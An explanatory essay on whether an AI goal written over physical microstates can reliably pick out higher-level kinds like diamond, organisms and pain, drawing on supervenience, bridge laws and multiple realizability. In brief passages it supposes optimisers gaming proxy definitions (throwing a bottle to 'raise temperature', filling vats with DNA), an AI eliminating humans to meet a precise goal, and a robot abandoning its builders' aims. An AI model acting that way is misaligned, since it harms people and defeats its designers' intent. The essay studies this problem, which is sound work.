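# Can a goal written at the level of physics reliably track higher-level kinds?

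## What it means to write a goal in physical terms

In decision theory, a utility function assigns a number to each way the world could be, and an agent with that function picks the action with the highest expected number. Economists use utility functions to model people, and AI researchers use them to describe what a machine is built to bring about. The theory doesn't specify what a "way the world could be" is. One option is a microstate, a complete physical description that lists particle positions and momenta, field values, or whatever else the most basic theory in use contains.

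People rarely want things that physics has a word for. They want fewer animals in pain, or a forest to survive, but "pain" and "forest" are higher-level kinds, categories that don't appear in the equations of particle physics. Can a utility function over microstates pick out these kinds? Would it still pick out the same ones if the agent's theory of physics changed, or if the agent optimized hard for high utility?

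### The goal as a composite

*An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* uses the term "reductive utility" for the view that a rational agent's preferences must take this physical form. On this view, the possibilities an agent has beliefs about are, more or less, physical configurations of the universe. Utility is a function from those configurations to real numbers, and a computer could calculate it to any desired precision. The essay argues against this view and points out one of its consequences. If the universe consists of quarks and utility depends on beauty or consciousness, the utility function must include a way to detect beauty or consciousness from the microstate, because that is its only input.

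In symbols, with $s$ for a microstate, a goal about a higher-level kind has the form

$$U(s) = u(f(s))$$

where $f$ turns the microstate into a higher-level description ("eleven sheep, two of them in pain") and $u$ puts a value on that description. The function $f$ is a coarse-graining: it sends an enormous number of microstates to the same description, since shifting one air molecule by a micron changes $s$ and leaves the sheep as they were. Ordinary disagreements about values are mostly disagreements about $u$. Whether a goal can be written in physical terms depends on $f$.

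*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) uses the same construction to carry a goal from an agent's old model of the world to a new one. A map $\phi$ sends states of the new model to states of the old, and composing it with the old utility function $U$ gives $U \circ \phi$, a utility function on the new states. De Blanc's map returns probabilities, and it is useful to let $f$ do the same, so that it can output "a sheep, with probability 0.9".

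$f$ has to be a rule, because it has too many inputs to list in a table. Tegmark (2014) points out in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* that a "goodness" function over particle arrangements would have to score more than a googolplex of them (a googolplex is 1 followed by $10^{100}$ zeros). The vast majority contain no stars, planets or people, so human experience is little guide to scoring them. The rule therefore has to apply far outside the cases that suggested it.

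### Diamond, and then harder things

Diamond is the standard simple case. *Ontology identification problem*, an article on Arbital, a website that collected explanations of AI alignment, defines the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms. (In a covalent bond, atoms share electrons.) Here $f$ counts these atoms and $u$ returns the count, so more is better. *Diamond maximizer* (Yudkowsky, 2015) defines a carbon atom as any nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons, and scores a whole history of the universe by adding up the time that carbon atoms spend bound to exactly four others. Yudkowsky chose diamond because it seemed physically well defined. If the problem stayed hard even for diamond, the complexity of human values could not be the only reason for the difficulty.

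Even this $f$ does not exactly match what people mean by "diamond". It counts the central carbon atom in each molecule of neopentane, a hydrocarbon that is a gas at room temperature, because that atom is bound to four other carbon atoms. It also leaves out atoms on the surface of a real diamond that lack a fourth carbon neighbour. Neither error would do much harm in an agent that wants the count as high as possible, because only one in five of neopentane's carbon atoms counts, while nearly all of those in a large diamond do. Lonsdaleite is a harder case. Its atoms have the same four bonds but stack in a different crystal pattern, so it scores as well as diamond. Yudkowsky accepts any crisp definition that has no unforeseen maximum at something people would not see as diamond. Mineralogists also call lonsdaleite "hexagonal diamond", so a definition that includes it may still meet this standard.

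If the goal were about organisms instead of diamonds, the function would have to take in particle positions and return the number of living things. It should count a bacterium and an oak, exclude a candle flame and a fresh corpse, and give a sensible count for a lichen, which is a fungus and an alga living as one body. For pain, it would have to return an amount of felt hurt, but there is no agreed thing to count that corresponds to the four carbon neighbours in diamond.

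Writing a goal in physical terms can also settle a moral question by accident. Arbital's example is defining "person" by brain regions and cognitive abilities. Such a definition determines whether chimpanzees count, since they have a smaller frontal cortex than humans and no recursive language, even if its author never considered them. Defining diamond raises a lower-stakes version of this problem, because carbon-14 bonds like ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. Yudkowsky's wording includes carbon-14, though a programmer who had never heard of isotopes would not have chosen whether to include it.

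### Supervenience and extension

Such a function would exist for organisms or pain, even if nobody could ever write it out, if being an organism or being in pain supervenes on physical properties. One set of properties supervenes on another when no two things can differ in the first without differing in the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) illustrates this with a perfect forger who copies El Greco's *A View of Toledo* down to the last molecule of pigment. The copy must have the same shapes and colours as the original, because those supervene on the microphysical make-up of a canvas.

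Supervenience means that identical microstates always get identical higher-level descriptions, which is the condition for $f$ to be a function. So if organisms and pains supervene on physics, a suitable $f$ exists, even if only as an endless table.

The state of the forgery's canvas also does not determine who painted it. A goal of preserving El Grecos therefore needs an $f$ that depends on the history of the world as well as the present state of the pigment. Biological kinds may be similar, since many biologists define a species partly by descent.

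The word "cannot" in the definition can mean either logically impossible or ruled out by the laws of nature. David Chalmers holds that a physical duplicate of a conscious person could logically lack all experience, even if the laws of nature rule this out. The weaker kind of supervenience, which holds only given those laws, is enough for $f$ to exist, because an agent acts in a universe whose laws are already in place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that just about everyone, including Cartesian dualists, accepts some version of the supervenience claim for minds.

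The extension of a term is the set of all cases to which it applies. For a higher-level kind, these cases are the microstates in which the kind is present, so the extension of "diamond" is every microstate with some diamond in it. For a yes-or-no kind, $f$ only has to test whether a microstate belongs to the extension. It doesn't have to define the kind as a dictionary would. A rule that picked out exactly the microstates containing organisms, even for an irrelevant reason, would serve an agent's goal as well as a rule that captured what "organism" means.

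### Bridge laws and the temperature of a gas

Supervenience guarantees that a function exists but doesn't provide a way to find it. The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel gave the classic account of how to find one. On his account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* describes it, one theory reduces to another when its laws follow logically from the other's laws together with bridge laws, which link the terms of the two theories.

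Nagel's main example is heat, and Anderson, in *The Reduction of Theories*, a set of lecture slides on Nagel's chapter, works through the algebra. Written per molecule, it goes as follows. Thermodynamics has a law for an ideal gas of $N$ molecules at pressure $P$ in a volume $V$:

$$PV = N k_B T$$

Here $T$ is temperature and $k_B$ is the Boltzmann constant. Statistical mechanics treats the gas as a crowd of moving particles and arrives at

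$$PV = \tfrac{2}{3} N \bar{E}$$

where $\bar{E}$ is the mean kinetic energy of a molecule's motion through space. The term $T$ appears nowhere in the mechanics, so no amount of deduction from mechanics alone could produce a law about it. Equating the two right-hand sides suggests the missing link:

$$\bar{E} = \tfrac{3}{2} k_B T$$

The bridge law links temperature to the mean kinetic energy of molecules, $\bar{E}$. When it is added to the mechanical equation, the thermodynamic one follows. Nagel insisted that the link is not true by the meanings of the words, since "temperature" in thermodynamics implies nothing about molecules. Some presentations treat the link as a convention for measuring $\bar{E}$, and others treat it as a hypothesis that experiments can check. NIST's *Kelvin*, a page from the US standards agency, likewise describes the Boltzmann constant as the bridge between energy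 and temperature.

Turned around, the bridge law is a coarse-graining:

$$f(s) = \frac{2}{3 N k_B} \sum_i \tfrac{1}{2} m_i v_i^2$$

A litre of room air holds about $2.5 \times 10^{22}$ molecules, each with three components of velocity, and $f$ reduces all of this to one number, the temperature. A thermostat's goal could then be $U(s) = -|f(s) - 293|$, which is highest when the air is at 293 kelvins (20 °C), or a mean kinetic energy of about $6.1 \times 10^{-21}$ joules per molecule. This turns a goal about temperature into a goal about masses and velocities. Success in doing the same for pain would mean finding a formula of this type.

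### Multiple realizability

The formula covers gases, but solids and plasmas have temperatures too. In a solid, a lattice confines the molecules to vibration, and in a plasma the molecules have broken apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* adds that even a vacuum can have a temperature, that of the radiation in it, and that the formula would divide by zero in that case.

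A kind is multiply realizable when different physical arrangements can make it up, and each such arrangement is a realizer of the kind. In *Multiple Realizability*, Polger (2024) includes possible realizers as well as actual ones. Pain is the usual example. Hilary Putnam observed in 1967 that mammals, birds, reptiles and octopuses all seem capable of pain despite their different nervous systems, and philosophers have since added programmed computers and Martians full of green slime as possible realizers.

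For a multiply realizable kind, $f$ can take the form of a program with branches: if the thing is a gas, apply this formula; if a solid, that one. The philosophers David Lewis and Jaegwon Kim defended reductions of roughly this sort, with separate bridge laws for separate types of structure. The weakness, for a goal, is that such a program covers only the structures its author thought of, and a capable agent might build new ones. (Jerry Fodor's better-known complaint is that a long "or" of unrelated realizers is unlikely to be a kind in any physical science.)

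A single, more abstract condition can sometimes replace all the branches. HyperPhysics' *A More General View of Temperature* quotes a textbook definition of temperature as a measure of an object's tendency to give up energy to its surroundings. That definition doesn't refer to molecules and also covers the vacuum, but it is still physics. So multiple realizability alone does not prove that a kind lacks a compact physical condition. No one has yet found a widely accepted condition of this sort for pain.

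### Four questions to keep apart

Even with a good $f$, the agent still has to apply it to its own model of the world. Making a goal refer to the same things however the agent represents the world is called the ontology identification problem. Arbital splits it into an unknown substrate (the programmers may not know what the universe is ultimately made of) and an unknown representation (they may not know how the agent's model encodes even the things they understand). *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that an AI agent learns its world-model during training and engineers do not craft it, so the representation problem can arise without any exotic physics.

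Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, argued that this supposedly single problem is an umbrella over several, of very different difficulty. The same goes for the claim that a goal "can be written in physical terms", which runs together at least four questions:

1. Does a physical condition for the kind exist? Supervenience is enough for a yes.
2. Can anyone write the condition down? For the temperature of a gas, yes. Tegmark thinks that the fraction of matter in the form of humans or *E. coli* is probably definable in terms of particles, but gives no definition.
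3. Does the condition survive a change of physical theory? A count of carbon atoms has nothing to count in a theory whose basic items are not atoms.
4. Does the condition hold when an agent optimises for it? The gas formula is reliable for a bottle standing on a table. An agent told to maximise $f$ could throw the bottle, which raises every $v_i^2$ on average and warms nothing.

Answering yes to one of these questions tells us little about the others. Physicists can fix the bottle example by measuring velocities relative to the gas as a whole, but they can do so because they already know what temperature is and can recognise the mistake. Organisms are harder. Every known cellular organism has DNA, so "contains DNA" looks like a reasonable physical sign of life, but an agent maximising the amount of DNA would fill vats with it and make no organisms. An $f$ with exactly the right extension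 could not fail in this way, because its score would be high only when the kind was present. The danger is an $f$ that matches the kind on the microstates people have examined but not on those that only an optimiser would reach.

### Five positions

Tegmark holds that only goals stated purely in physical quantities, such as energy or entropy, are guaranteed to stay well-defined as an AI grows more intelligent. Fodor and the philosophers who followed him hold that multiply realized kinds cannot be defined in physical terms, even though every instance of them is a physical event. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* proposes dropping the requirement that utility be a function of microstates. An agent could then value events described in its own higher-level terms, treating tables and chairs as no less basic than quarks. Others would define goals over computations, so that a mind counts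 as the same mind whether it runs on neurons or silicon chips. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) give mathematical conditions that guarantee one agent's concept can be recovered from another agent's model of the same data. This suggests that some higher-level kinds, such as the temperature of a gas, are patterns that any good model will contain.

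## The case for stating goals in physical quantities

Tegmark's argument for physical goals starts from an agent that discovers its goal refers to nothing. Programmers tell an AI to maximise the number of humans whose souls go to heaven, and it begins by promoting compassion and church attendance. It later reaches a complete scientific understanding of humans and finds that they have no souls. Tegmark thinks a goal of making human life as meaningful as possible could fail in the same way, as could any goal that depends on what people now believe about the world. Humans have even words like "beautiful" and "happy" because evolution gave them preferences that helped them reproduce, so a more intelligent system might not be able to define these words rigorously.

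A goal about energy looks safer than one about souls, because learning that there are no souls doesn't change how much energy anything has. According to Tegmark, the only goals people could program today that are guaranteed to stay well defined are those stated in physical quantities, such as particle arrangements, energy, entropy and causal entropy.

### Tegmark's candidates

Tegmark lists five quantities that an AI could maximise and that probably have a rigorous definition in terms of particles:

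- The fraction of all matter that is in the form of one organism, such as humans or *E. coli*. The model here is evolution, which rewards organisms for leaving more copies of themselves.
- Causal entropy, which Alex Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer proposed as a hallmark of intelligence. It measures how wide a range of future paths a system could still follow from its present state.
- The AI's ability to predict the future, as in AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent.
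- The computational capacity of the universe.
- The amount of consciousness in the universe, if Giulio Tononi is right that consciousness is integrated information.

None of these seems worth maximising. Tegmark rejects ordinary entropy too because, gravity aside, a universe at maximum entropy is uniform and unchanging. An agent that maximised the amount of consciousness might choose ten billion people in unbearable suffering over nine billion happy ones. Tegmark concludes that nobody has yet found a final goal for the universe that appears both definable and desirable. Humans seem to be a historical accident and are not the best solution to any well-defined physics problem, so an AI with a rigorously defined goal could probably achieve it better by eliminating them.

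The guarantee also covers less than the list does. Energy is already a term of physics, but "matter in the form of humans" is not. A human body carries about as many bacterial cells as human ones, and someone would have to decide whether those bacteria count, or a half-digested meal. Entropy involves a choice as well. Physicists often compute it from a coarse-graining, by taking

$$S = k_B \ln W$$

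where $W$ is the number of microstates that share the system's current large-scale description. With a finer description $W$ falls, though nothing has happened to the gas. Programmers who wanted an agent to maximise entropy would therefore have to choose a coarse-graining first.

An agent can also stop pursuing a goal that is still well defined, and stating the goal in physical terms does not prevent this. Tegmark (2017), in *Friendly AI*, imagines ants that build a robot much smarter than themselves to help with their anthills. Once the robot understands as much as a human does, it may prefer to do something else.

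The position doesn't depend on these candidates. A world full of thriving animals would be a desirable goal, and it too could be stated in physical terms if anyone could write a function $f$ that identifies the animals in a microstate.

### What an ideal reasoner could derive

If organisms supervene on physics, then the set of microstates that contain organisms exists. In *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation*, Chalmers and Jackson (2001) argue for the stronger claim that an ideal reasoner could work out the facts about organisms from a complete enough description of the world.

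Their reasoner starts with $P$, all the microphysical truths and the laws of physics. $P$ leaves open whether there are also angels, so they add $T$, a "that's all" clause. They add $I$, a "you are here" marker, because otherwise the reasoner couldn't tell whether it lives on Earth or on a lookalike planet whose lakes hold some other liquid. Finally, they add $Q$, which describes every experience anyone has, since whether a thing is hot or red may depend on the sensations it causes.

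From these premises, Chalmers and Jackson argue, ordinary truths such as "there are many living beings" follow *a priori*, meaning that the reasoner needs no further observation to reach them. The reasoner first changes only the scale of the description, moving from the microscopic to the shapes, masses, motions and composition of whole bodies, still in the language of physics. The reasoner then uses this large-scale description, along with how the bodies would look and feel, to judge which of them are water and which are alive. No human could hold all this in mind, so Chalmers and Jackson imagine a "virtual world" machine, in which a supercomputer stores $P$ and computes the large-scale structure, and a virtual reality device conveys the experiences. A person who had suspended every belief about the world could point the machine at a region and find out whether it contained water.

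The reasoner doesn't need a definition of "water" or "alive" to do this. Chalmers and Jackson illustrate the point with a Gettier case. Smith has good reason to believe that Jones owns a Ford, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones owns no Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Readers can see that Smith's belief is true and justified but that he doesn't *know* it, even though four decades of attempts had produced no accepted definition of knowledge. So a description that never uses the word "know" can settle whether someone knows something. This supports the case for physical goals, because $f$ could then be a procedure for judging cases and wouldn't need a formula like the one for temperature.

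Block and Stalnaker (1999), in *Conceptual Analysis, Dualism, and the Explanatory Gap*, deny that microphysics implies such truths *a priori*. They argue that "water" and "life" have no analysis that could support the derivation. Chalmers and Jackson agree that there is probably no precise analysis of manageable length, but reply that Smith's case shows none is necessary. Block and Stalnaker's better objection is that people judging imaginary cases from an armchair use theories and habits of method absorbed from scientific culture as well as their concepts, so someone with a different background could rationally judge otherwise. For example, when "jade" turned out to cover two minerals, people decided that there were two sorts of jade, but they kept "rheumatism" as the name of a syndrome after finding that several diseases lay behind it. Block and Stalnaker hold that principles such as simplicity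 guide these decisions, and that knowing the language is not enough to make them.

Chalmers and Jackson answer by imagining a world where some background belief, such as that the world is fairly simple, is false. People can still apply their concepts to that world, and a belief that is false there can't justify them in doing so. At most it helped them acquire the concepts. They concede that many concepts are indeterminate in places, and that "rheumatism" could just as reasonably have come to mean the most common of the diseases. Elpidorou (2014), in *Blocking the A Priori Passage*, argues that the reasoner needs principles linking the microphysical level to the macroscopic one, and that Chalmers and Jackson can't account for these without making their position trivial. *Reductive explanation, concepts, and a priori entailment* also finds their case unconvincing.

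Much of this matters less for goals than for the philosophy of mind. An AI can examine lakes and read how people use the word "alive", so it could carry out the derivation even if that relies on experience. But if Block and Stalnaker are right that the verdict depends on the judge's background, two flawless reasoners could return different sets of microstates for "organism", and the programmers would have to choose between them.

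The argument helps even less with pain, because $Q$ is one of its premises. A utility function over microstates takes only the physical description as input, and Chalmers and Jackson leave it open whether that description implies anything about experience. They add that concepts like "water" and "tiger" may depend on how things appear to us, so their argument supports a purely physical $f$ only for kinds that depend only on structure and behaviour.

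### A hundred cells

Even if an ideal reasoner could sort every microstate by higher-level kind, the resulting set might be too messy to write down, because supervenience sets no limit on how messy it can be. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Determination* notes that one form of supervenience would hold even if moving a single atom turned a world of conscious beings into a world of zombies.

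Specifying a kind in physical terms could take an extremely long description, even in a toy world. A world of 100 cells, each either on or off, has $2^{100}$ microstates, or about $1.27 \times 10^{30}$. A yes-or-no kind is any set of these microstates, so there are $2^{2^{100}}$ possible kinds. We can specify any of these kinds by going through the microstates in order and writing 1 for each that belongs and 0 for each that doesn't. The list is $2^{100}$ bits long and would fill about 160 quadrillion one-terabyte disks.

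Some kinds have shorter descriptions, but most do not. In any fixed code of zeros and ones, the number of descriptions at least 21 bits shorter than the full list is less than $2^{2^{100}-20}$. Dividing by the number of kinds gives less than $2^{-20}$, so fewer than one kind in a million can be shortened by even 21 bits out of $10^{30}$. A kind chosen by tossing a coin for each microstate would almost certainly have no description meaningfully shorter than the full list.

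"More than half the cells are on" is a kind too. Its full list is as long as any other, and about $5.8 \times 10^{29}$ microstates belong to it. Two of these can have as few as two lit cells in common. Yet the whole condition is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{100} x_i > 50$$

with $x_i = 1$ for a cell that is on and 0 for one that is off. Like temperature, then, this kind has very different realizers and a short physical definition.

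The philosopher Christian List gives the infinite version of the counting argument. If there are infinitely many possible physical worlds, there are uncountably many sets of them, too many to number first, second, third and so on. A language has only countably many sentences, so no sentence of physics describes almost any of these sets. List validly concludes that supervenience doesn't imply that a higher-level language is translatable into physics. But List also calls the translatable case highly special, which is weaker evidence about organisms than it sounds, because people don't pick their kinds at random from all possible sets. English also has only countably many sentences, so every kind it can describe is already one of the rare sets that some sentence describes.

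Human brains are finite, which is evidence that organisms and experiences are not like the coin-toss kinds. Suppose a person looks at cards showing the 100 cells and reliably sorts them into members and non-members of some kind. The phrase "the cards this person would accept", together with a description of the person, then describes the kind completely. Even if that took $10^{20}$ bits, it would be less than one ten-billionth of the length of the full list. Any kind that a person can reliably recognise therefore belongs to the tiny minority with short descriptions. Nobody sees a real microstate, so for organisms the description would also need a program that computes what the person would see and measure, much as the virtual world machine does. The description would then be longer, but still far shorter than the list.

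This supports the physical position only for ordinary cases. A person who sorted one card a second for a century would get through about three billion of the $10^{30}$ cards, and an astronomical number of kinds would fit all those verdicts but differ on the remaining cards. The person may have no settled verdict on a strange card. Chalmers and Jackson accept that some concepts do not determinately apply or fail to apply in possibilities very different from what we take the actual world to be like. The person might also make mistakes, such as taking a good robot dog for a living one. So "what this person would call alive" and "what is alive" are different kinds, and the argument provides a short description of the first.

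Pain is an even harder case. Some physical process in a person's brain leads them to report that a burn hurts, which suggests that a compact physical condition could identify pain in that brain. But people judge pain in others mostly from behaviour and from likeness to themselves. They often disagree about whether an octopus is in pain, so a program has no reliable judgments to copy in such cases.

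### Determination without definition

In 1975 the philosophers Geoffrey Hellman and Frank Thompson argued that physical facts could determine all the other facts even if nobody could define the other facts in physical terms. Butterfield (2011), in *Emergence, Reduction and Supervenience*, gives a detailed account of their argument. Determination is supervenience applied to whole scientifically possible structures. Definition asks for more. For "organism" there would have to be a formula $\varphi$, with only physical terms in it, such that

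$$\forall x\,(\text{Organism}(x) \leftrightarrow \varphi(x))$$

holds in every one of those structures.

Hellman and Thompson had to address a theorem that seems to remove the difference between the two conditions. In 1953 the logician Evert Beth proved that they are equivalent for theories in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not", in which every formula is finite. If fixing the physical terms fixes "organism" in every model of such a theory (every structure in which the theory is true), then some finite formula in physical terms defines "organism". This looks like exactly the guarantee needed by someone who wants to write goals in physical language.

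Hellman and Thompson avoided this result by denying that the scientifically possible structures are all the models of a first-order theory. Any such theory that includes arithmetic has non-standard models, in which extra "numbers" come after all the ordinary ones. Scientists would reasonably exclude these models, and Beth's theorem doesn't apply to the class of structures that remains. In a 1977 paper, Hellman and Thompson used truth in arithmetic as an example. Every sentence of arithmetic can be given a code number. The numbers and how they add and multiply determine which codes belong to true sentences, yet Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly those codes. The underlying facts therefore determine arithmetical truth, even though it has no finite definition in their vocabulary.

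So determination doesn't guarantee a definition. It is much less clear whether "organism" resembles arithmetical truth, since people easily sort dogs from rocks, but no mechanical procedure could sort all the arithmetical truths from the falsehoods. The problem can't arise in the 100-cell world, because each kind's list is a finite definition of it.

Some philosophers allow infinitely long formulas to get the guarantee back. Leuenberger (2018), in *Global Supervenience Without Reducibility*, traces one such argument to Frank Jackson and Robert Stalnaker, who concluded that supervening properties are always definable if formulas may be infinite. Stalnaker can hold this view and still reject *a priori* derivation, because a definition can hold in every possible world without anyone being able to find it by reflection. Leuenberger replies that the argument needs an upper limit on the size of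 possible worlds, and that there is none. An agent with a goal can ignore this dispute, since it couldn't evaluate an infinite formula.

Even where Beth's theorem applies, the definition may be extremely long. Butterfield remarks that if a definition may run to a billion pages or more, nobody can be sure that aesthetic or mental properties lack one. In *Definability and Interpolation in Philosophy*, van Benthem (2026) suggests that a reduction should hardly trouble anti-reductionists if its definition is too unwieldy for bounded agents to grasp. A machine could grasp a longer definition than a person could. At 3,000 characters a page, a billion pages come to about three terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. The people who wrote the goal could store and run the definition, but they couldn't read it through to check that it meant what they wanted.

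A more basic limitation is that Beth's theorem starts from a theory that already contains both vocabularies and ties them together tightly enough to fix the higher-level term. Similarly, Neil Dewar, Samuel Fletcher and Laurenz Hudetz later showed that supervenience implies reducibility if the two languages agree wherever they share vocabulary and a single theory can describe both levels together. List accepts the result but thinks the second condition comes close to assuming explicit bridge laws. In *Supervenience, Reduction, and Translation*, Dewar shows that certain mathematical constraints on the supervenience relation also guarantee reducibility. To use Beth's theorem for "organism", the programmers would first need a joint theory of physics and biology that settled which physical systems are alive, and biologists still disagree about whether viruses are.

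## The case that multiply realized kinds escape physical definition

Hellman and Thompson's doubts about physical definitions came from an argument about pain and money. In a footnote quoted by Kim (1992) in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, they argue that physically different things can do the same job, so a word for the job may "elude physical definition". They cite Jerry Fodor, who was building on Hilary Putnam. Fodor and Putnam were writing about what science can reduce to physics, not about goals, so some of their argument may not apply to a utility function.

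### Pain in a mammal and an octopus

In the 1960s several philosophers held that pain is a brain state in the way that light is electromagnetic radiation. In *The Nature of Mental States* (1967), Putnam accepted that temperature is mean molecular kinetic energy, and he thought it perverse to call the claim "pains are brain states" unintelligible, but he thought the claim was probably false.

For the brain-state theory to be true of pain, a single physical-chemical state would have to occur in every creature in pain, whether its brain is a mammal's, a reptile's or an octopus's. No physically possible creature could be in that state without feeling pain, and any extraterrestrial that felt pain would have to be in it too. Putnam didn't rule this out. Octopus eyes and mammal eyes evolved separately, from different kinds of cells, and he considered the results virtually identical, so perhaps the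 same state for pain also evolved separately in different species. But the theory is meant to cover every psychological state. It fails if even one, such as hunger, has different physical correlates in mammals and octopuses, and Putnam thought it overwhelmingly likely that at least one does.

Putnam himself proposed that pain is a functional state, so its causes and effects make it pain, whatever it consists of. He described an organism by a table that gives, for each combination of internal state and sensory input, the probabilities of the next internal state and of the organism's movements. A creature can feel pain if the right kind of table describes it, and it is in pain when its inputs belong to a certain subset. Such a creature would have something like a preference ordering and an ability to learn from experience. The inputs in the subset would come from sensors that normally signal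 damage or dangerous temperatures and pressures, and the creature would rank them very low. Putnam also required that the creature have no parts that separately fit such a description, so that a swarm of bees would not count as a single creature that feels pain.

Behaviour alone could not replace the table. If a surgeon cuts all the motor nerves of two animals, they will behave identically, since neither can move. If the surgeon also cuts the pain fibres of one, only the other will feel pain.

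A defender of the brain-state theory could still join all the realizers with "or" and call the result a single physical state. Putnam replied that this "does not have to be taken seriously" and gave no reason.

### Fodor on money

Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, supplied a reason. The special sciences are all the sciences except basic physics. A law of one of them has the form

$$S_1x \to S_2x$$

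which means that situations of type $S_1$ bring about situations of type $S_2$. Reducing it to physics takes two bridge laws and a physical law:

$$S_1x \leftrightarrow P_1x, \qquad S_2x \leftrightarrow P_2x, \qquad P_1x \to P_2x$$

Reduction works in some everyday cases. Cooks know that baking soda bubbles when mixed with something sour. Millikan's *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"* identifies baking soda with NaHCO₃ and sourness with hydrogen ions, so the bubbles of carbon dioxide can be predicted from chemistry.

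Fodor's example of a law that resists this treatment is Gresham's law. If two kinds of money have the same face value but one is intrinsically worth more, people hoard the better kind and spend the other. To reduce the law, we would need a physical predicate for "monetary exchange". Some exchanges involve strings of wampum, some involve dollar bills, and some involve signing a cheque. A physical description that covered them all would be, in Fodor's phrase, "wildly disjunctive":

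$$Sx \leftrightarrow P_1x \lor P_2x \lor \dots \lor P_nx$$

Fodor accepted that every exchange of money is a physical event, a view he called token physicalism. He denied that the physical description covering all these exchanges names a natural kind of physics, meaning a category that appears in the laws of physics. Many physical properties do not appear in those laws. One of his examples is being moved to within three miles of the Eiffel Tower, which no science has a law about.

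If each $P_i$ lawfully causes a realizer of $S_2$, then it follows by logic alone that anything on the first list of realizers causes something on the second. Fodor agreed that this generalisation would be true but denied that it would be a law. It is a law that sunlight on green plants produces carbohydrates, and a law that friction produces heat. It follows that sunlight-on-plants-or-friction produces carbohydrates-or-heat, but he did not think this was a law. He admitted that he was explaining "kind" in terms of "law" and had no independent account of either.

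His account also explains why the laws of economics and psychology have exceptions even if the laws of physics have none. Some realizer of $S_1$ may have no lawful connection to any realizer of $S_2$. When that realizer occurs, the law linking $S_1$ to $S_2$ fails even though every physical law holds.

Putnam later used a wooden peg to argue that physics can fail to explain even single events. A cubical peg 15/16 of an inch across goes through a one-inch square hole but not through a round hole one inch in diameter. Putnam said the dimensions of the peg and holes explain this and a description of their particles doesn't. Sober (1999) replies in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism* that the description of the particles is still an explanation, just with more detail than Putnam wanted. Even if different cigarettes contain different carcinogens, chemistry still explains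 why smokers get cancer.

Sober's definition of multiple realizability matters more for goals than the peg does. It implies that if $A_i$ realizes $P$, then anything with $A_i$ necessarily has $P$. So anyone who uses multiple realizability to argue against reduction has already accepted supervenience, and therefore that $f$ exists.

### Kim on jade

Kim thought that Fodor's premise, if true, was a problem for psychology. His analogy was jade, which is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different molecular structures. In his example, people have observed millions of jade samples, all green, so "jade is green" looks like a well-confirmed law. But if every sample was jadeite, they are no evidence about the colour of nephrite.

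A law is normally projectible, meaning that observed instances give reason to expect the same of the next one. Kim argues that we can't allow this for arbitrary "or" categories. His example uses letters, but the same point can be made with birds. If we did allow it, black ravens would confirm "everything that is a raven or a swan is black", which implies that swans are black, even if nobody had looked at a swan. An "or" category is acceptable when its halves are alike in the relevant ways, as in "African emerald or non-African emerald".

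Kim then asks why pain is any more fit for scientific laws than jade. Suppose psychologists have confirmed that sharp pains at random intervals cause anxiety in humans. Martians are wired differently, so the human data give little reason to expect the same of them. A functionalist might answer that pain is the more abstract property of having some state that plays the pain role. Kim replies that if $N_h$, $N_r$ and $N_m$ are all the states that play that role, in humans, reptiles and Martians respectively, then having some state that plays it is the same as having $N_h$ or $N_r$ or $N_m$. So if that disjunction is unfit for laws, pain is too.

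Kim's own structure-by-structure bridge laws, which he called local reductions, have this form for a structure $T$:

$$Tx \to (\text{Pain}(x) \leftrightarrow P_Tx)$$

If human brains turned out to vary too much for a single human law, $T$ could shrink to one person at one time, which would make research hopeless but wouldn't change the principle. According to Kim, either pain in general is a disjunctive physical property, or "pain" is a useful concept that, like "jade" or "table", picks out no single property in the world. On the second option, creatures would still be in pain, just as there are still tables.

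McClamrock rejects Kim's conclusion in *Emergence Unscathed*. The Martian example does look weaker than the jade one, because a difference in wiring need not affect anxiety. Putnam had already noticed that some regularities come from how we identify the states. Nobody would call an animal thirsty if it never tried to drink and drinking never satisfied it, so anything we call thirst will behave somewhat like human thirst, whatever it is made of.

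Fodor (1997), in a second paper called *Special Sciences*, answered that pain differs from jade because new kinds of creature could always add to the list of things that realize pain, while jade is only ever jadeite or nephrite. Whether there are laws about pain is then a question about the world, which Kim can't settle by pointing out that the realizers vary. As Fodor put it, "only God gets to decide whether there are laws about pains". Kim's deeper worry was how such different physical processes could all obey one higher-level law, and Fodor admitted that he had no idea.

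Loewer (2009), in *Why Is There Anything Except Physics?*, distinguishes a mild and a strong version of Fodor's view. On the mild version, economics has its own concepts and evidence, but physics fixes all the laws there are. On the strong version, which Loewer attributes to Fodor, the laws of economics are further facts that physics does not fix. Loewer finds this immensely implausible, since the particles in an economy follow only the laws of physics. The mild version is easier to believe and more favorable for an agent with a physics-level goal. If physics fixes which regularities hold, there is a physical reason why varied realizers behave alike, and someone might find it. Millikan likewise asks why they would behave alike except by accident.

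### How often does it happen?

Putnam and Fodor mostly assumed that brains differ in the relevant ways. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale (1999), in *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, pointed out that neuroscientists work as if this were false. They map brain areas in different species using the same scheme, and much of what they know about human vision comes from cats and monkeys. Bechtel and Mundale thought philosophers had compared psychological states coarsely, so that an octopus and a person are both simply "hungry", while comparing brain states in fine detail. When both kinds of state are compared at the same level of detail, much of the mismatch disappears.

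Putnam's example of the eye shows that whether two structures count as the same depends on how finely they are described. An octopus eye and a human eye both have a lens that projects an image onto a retina, so they match at that level. But the light-sensitive cells point towards the light in an octopus and away from it in a human, so the eyes differ under a finer description.

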